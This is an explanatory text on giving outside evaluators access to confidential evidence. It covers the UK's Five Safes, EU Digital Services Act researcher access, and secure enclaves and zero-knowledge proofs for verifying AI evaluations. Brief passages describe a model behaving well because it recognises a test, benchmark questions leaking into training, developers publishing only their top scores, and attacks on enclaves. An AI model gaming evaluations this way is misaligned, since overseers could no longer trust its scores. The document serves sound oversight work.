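Statistics offices rarely publish their most detailed records, which describe individual people and firms. Many instead let approved researchers use the records under a framework called the Five Safes, which Felix Ritchie devised at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) in 2003. The framework divides the decision about access into five questions, about the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs.

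Suppose an economist wants to know whether apprenticeships raise people's later earnings. To find out, she needs education records linked to tax records.

A researcher must first get her project approved. A panel of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics, considers whether the research would serve the public good and whether it raises ethical problems. The department that supplied the records must also agree to the use. The Authority publishes a list of approved projects, so anyone can see who is using the data and why.

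The second question is whether the researcher can be trusted with the records. She needs a suitable degree or research experience, and she must take a confidentiality course and pass a test. If she unlawfully discloses someone's personal information, she can go to prison for up to two years.

She then works inside the ONS's Secure Research Service, from a secure room or over an approved connection from her university. The system has no internet access, and she can't download or copy anything from it. The data contain no names or addresses, though a determined person might still recognise someone from an unusual combination of job, age and town.

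Finally, the economist submits her outputs, such as a table of average earnings by trade and town, to ONS staff for checking. If one cell describes only three apprentice stonemasons, the staff will usually reject it, because the service normally requires at least ten people behind each figure. They also look for results that reveal confidential information when combined. If one table shows that 12 local employers paid apprentices £2.4 million in total, and another shows that 11 of them paid £1.9 million, a reader can subtract and learn that the twelfth paid £500,000. The staff check only for confidentiality and cannot reject her conclusions for embarrassing the education ministry.

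Several thousand people in the UK hold this accreditation, and the US Census Bureau runs more than 30 secure research centres on similar lines. Ritchie and others who have managed such facilities report that most of the breaches they know of were mistakes or short cuts, such as showing a colleague an unchecked result, rather than attempts to identify anyone. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete. A facility that had seen no deliberate misuse in 1,000 projects could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, and a researcher who memorised a figure might never be caught.

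In 2016, Australia's health department relied on safe data alone when it published medical billing records for about 2.9 million people, with names removed and identity numbers encrypted. Researchers at the University of Melbourne soon decrypted the doctors' numbers, and later showed that they could recognise some patients from known facts such as the dates of their operations. Anyone could download the file, so the department could not get the copies back.

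### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The ONS can give researchers access to its records because the state already has them. Social media companies hold their own data, and until recently researchers depended on whatever the companies chose to offer, as *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, notes. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as harm to elections, public health or children. Article 40 gives outsiders a way to check those assessments.

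Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. To get internal data, they have to become "vetted researchers", a status that covers one project and one set of data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven requirements for this status. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early application to study political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The table shows the requirements alongside the results of that application.

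| Requirement | Did the TikTok application meet it? |
|---|---|
| The researcher belongs to a research organisation | No; the supporting documents were in the wrong language |
| The researcher is independent of commercial interests | No; too little explanation |
| The application discloses who funds the research | Yes |
| The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential | No; too little proof |
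| The project needs the data and the period requested | No; too little justification |
| The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Yes |
| The researcher will publish the results free of charge | No; unclear how publication would protect personal data |

The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to grant access. For most large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but its opinion isn't binding. If the deciding regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data and sets the terms, which may include a secure setting like the ONS's. It can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

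Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a data request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to serve the same purpose, and the regulator then decides. A platform therefore can't refuse because it dislikes the researcher or expects bad publicity. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for not complying with the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

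### The first year of Article 40

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied as soon as the online portal opened and were rejected on 19 February, about 80 working days later. Two members of the team had helped test the procedure in a pilot, but they still misjudged it. They wrote the kind of proposal that wins research grants, but the regulator needed a legal case that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

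*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. One of the first applicants was AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that wants Google's internal data on how AI summaries above search results affect visits to other websites. In mid-September regulators had still approved none of the applications for internal data, according to Bruns's notes on a Hamburg conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

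Some of the delay comes from caution about a new procedure, and some from one Irish regulator handling most of the work. The platforms have objected that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although Weller pointed out that some platforms sell such data to customers. Researchers also have to know what data to request. The detailed rules, available on EUR-Lex, require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these need not be complete, and Weller has found them superficial so far.

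The scheme will soon apply to an AI company. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

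If they are right, a vetted researcher could ask for records of how often ChatGPT's safeguards failed in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI might answer that chat falls outside the designation, or that the records would show people how to defeat the safeguards. A regulator would then decide, and no outside researcher can demand such a decision today. Article 40 would be little help in studying models used only inside a company, because the designation concerns a service that the public uses.

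### What AI oversight could borrow

The three systems divide the work differently.

| Question | Drug trial reports | UK official statistics | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | The EMA | A panel of the UK Statistics Authority | The regulator where the platform is based |
| What can the data's supplier do? | Propose redactions and explain the harm | Decline a use of its records | Ask for changes on two grounds |
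| Who checks results before publication? | Nobody; the redacted reports are public | ONS staff, for confidentiality only | No routine official check |
| Who else can examine the evidence? | Anyone who registers | Other accredited researchers with approved projects | Other vetted researchers |

In all three, someone other than the company or person under study makes the final decision on access. The ONS employee who rejects the stonemasons' cell has no stake in whether apprenticeships work, whereas Anthropic had a stake in METR's findings when it chose which passages to cut. If a public body had applied a published rule to the same passages, readers would have better reason to believe that the cuts protected only secrets.

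In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues examined audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that requiring audits of AI would achieve little unless the institutions around them are carefully designed, including who gets access and who oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and product testing laboratories. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises accounting firms in the United States, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

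A public body can also control access poorly. It may be slow, as regulators have been under Article 40, or it may be a party to the dispute, as the US Commerce Department was when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. The UK's arrangements reduce these risks somewhat by publishing every approved project. An AI regulator could likewise publish each request, along with its decision and reasons.

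A public body that gave researchers access to AI safety evidence would need a legal right to obtain that evidence, as well as a secure facility. The UK has had secure facilities for two decades, yet a taskforce of experts found in September 2026 that researchers still face serious barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Secure facilities don't help if platforms don't supply the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had trial reports to release because companies must submit evidence before they can sell a drug, but it still lacked the reports it hadn't requested.

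### Where the comparison fails

Slow access is a bigger problem for research on AI models than on drugs, because developers can release a new model while researchers wait. The Tamiflu that Cochrane assessed in 2014 was the same molecule that Roche had tested in the 1990s. But if a researcher had applied to study Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, 7 April 2026, an 80-day review like Ireland's would have ended in late July, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Slow access would still suit questions about past events, such as how long a filter was off or what agents did during a break-in, because the answers don't change.

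Trade secrets are also harder to protect in AI than in medicine. Doshi and colleagues saw few commercial reasons for secrecy once a drug is on sale, and found nothing commercially sensitive in the reports the EMA gave them. A patent usually protects a drug even after its formula is public. AI developers mostly rely on secrecy to protect their training methods, so a rival that learned one could often use it.

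Checking outputs would also be harder. ONS staff can check a table against the ten-person rule in minutes, and the economist knows the rule in advance. There is no comparable rule for judging how much an estimate of research speed reveals about a training method. An evaluator who studies a model's activations may produce millions of numbers, which no official could read and which might help someone reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, but people relying on the summary would have to trust the system that wrote it.

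The greatest difference is that some AI safety evidence is dangerous to know. If the economist remembers one person's salary, she has invaded that person's privacy, but the harm is small and she has little reason to use the figure. A researcher who reads a model's correct answer to a hard question about making a pathogen can remember dangerous information after she leaves, and no check on her written results can prevent that. For such material, the controls have to apply before she reads it, by limiting who gets access and what they can see. A regulator could remove the answers and still let her see how many questions the testers asked, how experts graded the replies, how often the filters failed and which tests the company left out of its report.

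## Testing in secure enclaves and proving claims cryptographically

The UK's statistics office protects confidential records by vetting the people who use them and checking what they take away. Some AI researchers are working on a method that depends less on trusting people. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions onto a machine that runs the test and releases only the result, so neither has to show its secrets to the other.

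### Why evaluators hide their questions

Outside evaluators usually test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers. If a later model is trained on those questions, it can score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

Developers can promise not to store an evaluator's test questions, but the evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise, and the questions could still leak by accident. An evaluator could keep its questions safe by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no frontier developer that has done this to keep a benchmark secret.

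A secure enclave could protect both secrets. It is hardware that runs a computation which even the machine's owner cannot read or change.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous questions about biology, and an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions to test the claim. The steps below follow Trask and colleagues' procedure but add published fingerprints and a public log, as in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

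1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. This is a hash, like the ones in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, and it changes if any of the weights change. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of its questions and scoring code.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.
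3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. This signed list is the hardware attestation. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software it expected. It also gives the chip a random number to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
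4. Both sides submit their code, which they can develop using a dummy model and dummy questions. The enclave runs nothing until each side has approved the other's code.
5. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave checks them against the published fingerprints.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases the agreed result, such as "refused 987 of 1,000". A second attestation ties that result to the fingerprints and goes into the public log. The enclave then erases everything and shuts down.

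A score out of 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, far too little to leak a model's weights or a set of questions. But the code that runs the model could be written to send the questions out some other way, and the developer may not want the evaluator to read that code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes basic operations such as adding and multiplying, and excludes anything that could send data over a network.

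### Three pilots

| | OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | University of Cambridge, 2025 | Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed commercial model of undisclosed size |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished questions from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
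| Hardware | Nvidia H100 GPU | Amazon processors, no GPU | One Nvidia H100 GPU |
| Extra cost of using an enclave | Under 5%, cited from earlier work | About 2.2 times the cost without one | Under 5%, cited from Nvidia |
| Published findings | Time taken | Speed, cost and benchmark scores | No scores |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 pilot, which used PySyft, privacy software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation. The model and questions were public stand-ins for secret ones, so the pilot missed its main goal, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

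The Cambridge prototype produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors outside it and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, a much more cautious estimate than the 5% cited in the other pilots.

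To fit the model into the enclave's memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored its weights less precisely. This compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then deploy the full model based on the copy's audit. But the certificate confirms only the copy's origin, not that it behaves like the full model. Both versions gave toxic replies at similar rates (2.4% and 2.6%), yet testing the copy for dangerous biological knowledge could easily underestimate the full model.

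The design would also let customers check which model they are using. Each reply would come from an enclave, with an attestation that it was produced by the same model that received the audited score.

Google DeepMind's pilot was the first with real secrets on both sides. The auditing organisation AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on topics such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. AVERI's staff read and graded the answers themselves, so they learned about as much as they would from ordinary black-box testing, but the questions were better protected.

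Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the August announcement of the pilot, that Google could not see the evaluators' questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, qualify this in the technical report. Rewriting the program that ran Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI could neither inspect all of the code nor restrict all of it to approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

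An enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it wanted to hide its questions from. An evaluator that trusted Google less could ask to rent the enclave from another company, though Google would then have to trust that company with Gemini's weights.

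### How enclaves can fail

Security researchers have found ways to break several kinds of enclave. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, while others interfere with the memory or the hardware. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". That exclusion matters most if one of the two parties controls the building where the machine is kept.

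Once a flaw is known, manufacturers can often fix it, and users can reject attestations from machines without the fix. But the fix can't undo an earlier leak. This is more serious for model weights than for ordinary test questions, because an evaluator can write new questions.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. This makes the result more reliable but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. They would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking all three, which they would need to do to fake every result. But they would have about a 14% chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to steal the model or the questions.

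### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. Her friend claims that the colours differ. She puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If he couldn't see any difference, he would have about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers she can be almost certain that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

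To prove that a model produced a reply, a company has to do something similar for billions of multiplications and additions. It first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. It then encodes a record of the calculation so that a single false step spoils a large share of the record, which a few random checks will almost certainly find. If a false step spoiled a quarter of the record, 100 checks would miss it less than once in a trillion times. The company also mixes random numbers into the record so the checks don't reveal the weights. A hash of the record determines which places to check, so the company can't choose them.

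South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to certify the benchmark scores of private models. These proofs don't need a secure chip, but generating them takes far more computing power than running the model, which has made them impractical for large models.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free research prototype it had built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for. A routing service could have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker could have altered the text. Evaluators likewise can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

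Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. That speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes and the rate falls to about 17 tokens a second for a single request.

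*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the model's weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each full-length request needs a proof of almost 19 megabytes, which someone without the weights can check in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

At these rates, FlashProve is practical for a short safety test. If an evaluator asked 1,000 questions and each exchange used the maximum of 1,024 tokens, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, and storing them would take 19 gigabytes. Checking them would take just under five hours.

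Proving every reply to every customer would be impractical, because a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the reply itself. Even proving a random 1% of replies would add 70% to 95% to a provider's GPU time. But customers may not need many proofs to detect cheating. FlashProve produces proofs after the model has replied, so a customer could collect the replies and then choose which ones the provider must prove. If the provider had secretly sent 5% of requests to a cheaper model, 100 random checks would have more than a 99% chance of catching at least one of them.

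The limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, is a bigger problem for safety testing. It covers both the question and the answer, so it rules out most tests of AI agents, because agents can work for hours and write far more than that.

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the computer-checked version and the running code match. The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has no such guarantees. A mistake in that program is more likely to leak information about the weights than to let a false claim through, because a separate program decides which proofs to accept.

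FlashProve keeps the provider's model secret but not the evaluator's questions. The provider runs the model and sees every question, so an evaluator who wants to keep a benchmark private still needs an enclave or a promise of confidentiality. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress" and demonstrated the system on another company's public model, not on Claude.

### What a valid proof leaves open

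Both methods can show that a stated test ran on a stated set of weights, but a model's safety also depends on the software around it. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors, a FlashProve proof could have confirmed that each reply came from the right weights, but it would not have revealed that the filters were off. An enclave attestation could have revealed this if Anthropic had run the filters inside the enclave and someone had compared the software's hash with the expected one.

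A proof also can't show that the test was good. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the enclave will still certify the misleading score. The evaluator could publish secret questions once they were no longer useful, so that critics could judge them. Anyone could then use the fingerprint to confirm that the published questions were the ones the evaluator had asked.

The value of verification depends on how often companies would otherwise misreport results. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. If one in ten companies whose models failed would report a pass anyway, a reported pass should raise the reader's estimate to about 63%. Proof that the model passed would raise it only to 66%. A test that passed only 20% of unsafe models would raise it to 77% even without proof. If half the companies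 with failing models would lie, proof would matter more, because an unproven pass on the original test would raise the estimate only to 57%.

Companies can also mislead readers even when every result they publish is true. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of one point, the best score would be about two points too high on average. A valid proof of that score would make the score look more trustworthy than it was.

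An enclave could help here if it automatically posted every result to a public log. But in Trask and colleagues' procedure, the two sides choose who receives the result, so they could agree to keep it private. The side that rented the machine could also switch it off before the test finished. A log entry at the start of each test would show readers that a result was missing, but it would not reveal tests the company had run elsewhere.

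The evidence that outsiders have found hardest to get is mostly not the result of a computation. METR learned that a survey response was missing by asking Anthropic, and it found gaps in OpenAI's transcripts partly by talking to researchers. A company could publish hashes of its logs so that outsiders could detect any later changes, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the logs were complete or whether anyone had read them. Evaluators also can't use cryptography to learn what worries the staff.

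Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving only approved models, as part of the slowdown Amodei wants. This would work only for chips the regulator knew about, because a proof that one machine ran an approved model is no evidence about what another machine was doing.

### From pilots to routine use

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could give evaluators deeper access without exposing secrets, but that the tools would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. FlashProve has since made proofs much faster. The Google pilot shows that an enclave can hold a commercial model, but it used a small one that fits on a single GPU. The largest models need many chips, and the traffic between those chips could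 leak information.

Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. That matches the 2024 pilot, in which human work took up nearly all the time. They want an equivalent of the lock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without requiring them to inspect the certificates. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

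In ordinary commercial use, according to noze, the proof a company can show an auditor is still a log. The auditor has to trust whoever kept it. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts AI models for businesses, doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

Developers could adopt one part of these schemes immediately by publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights in each system card. Customers couldn't yet compare it with anything, but an embedded evaluator or a regulator with access to the company's servers could check whether customers were getting the tested weights. Even a harmless update would change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to publish a new one each time and explain which old test results still applied.
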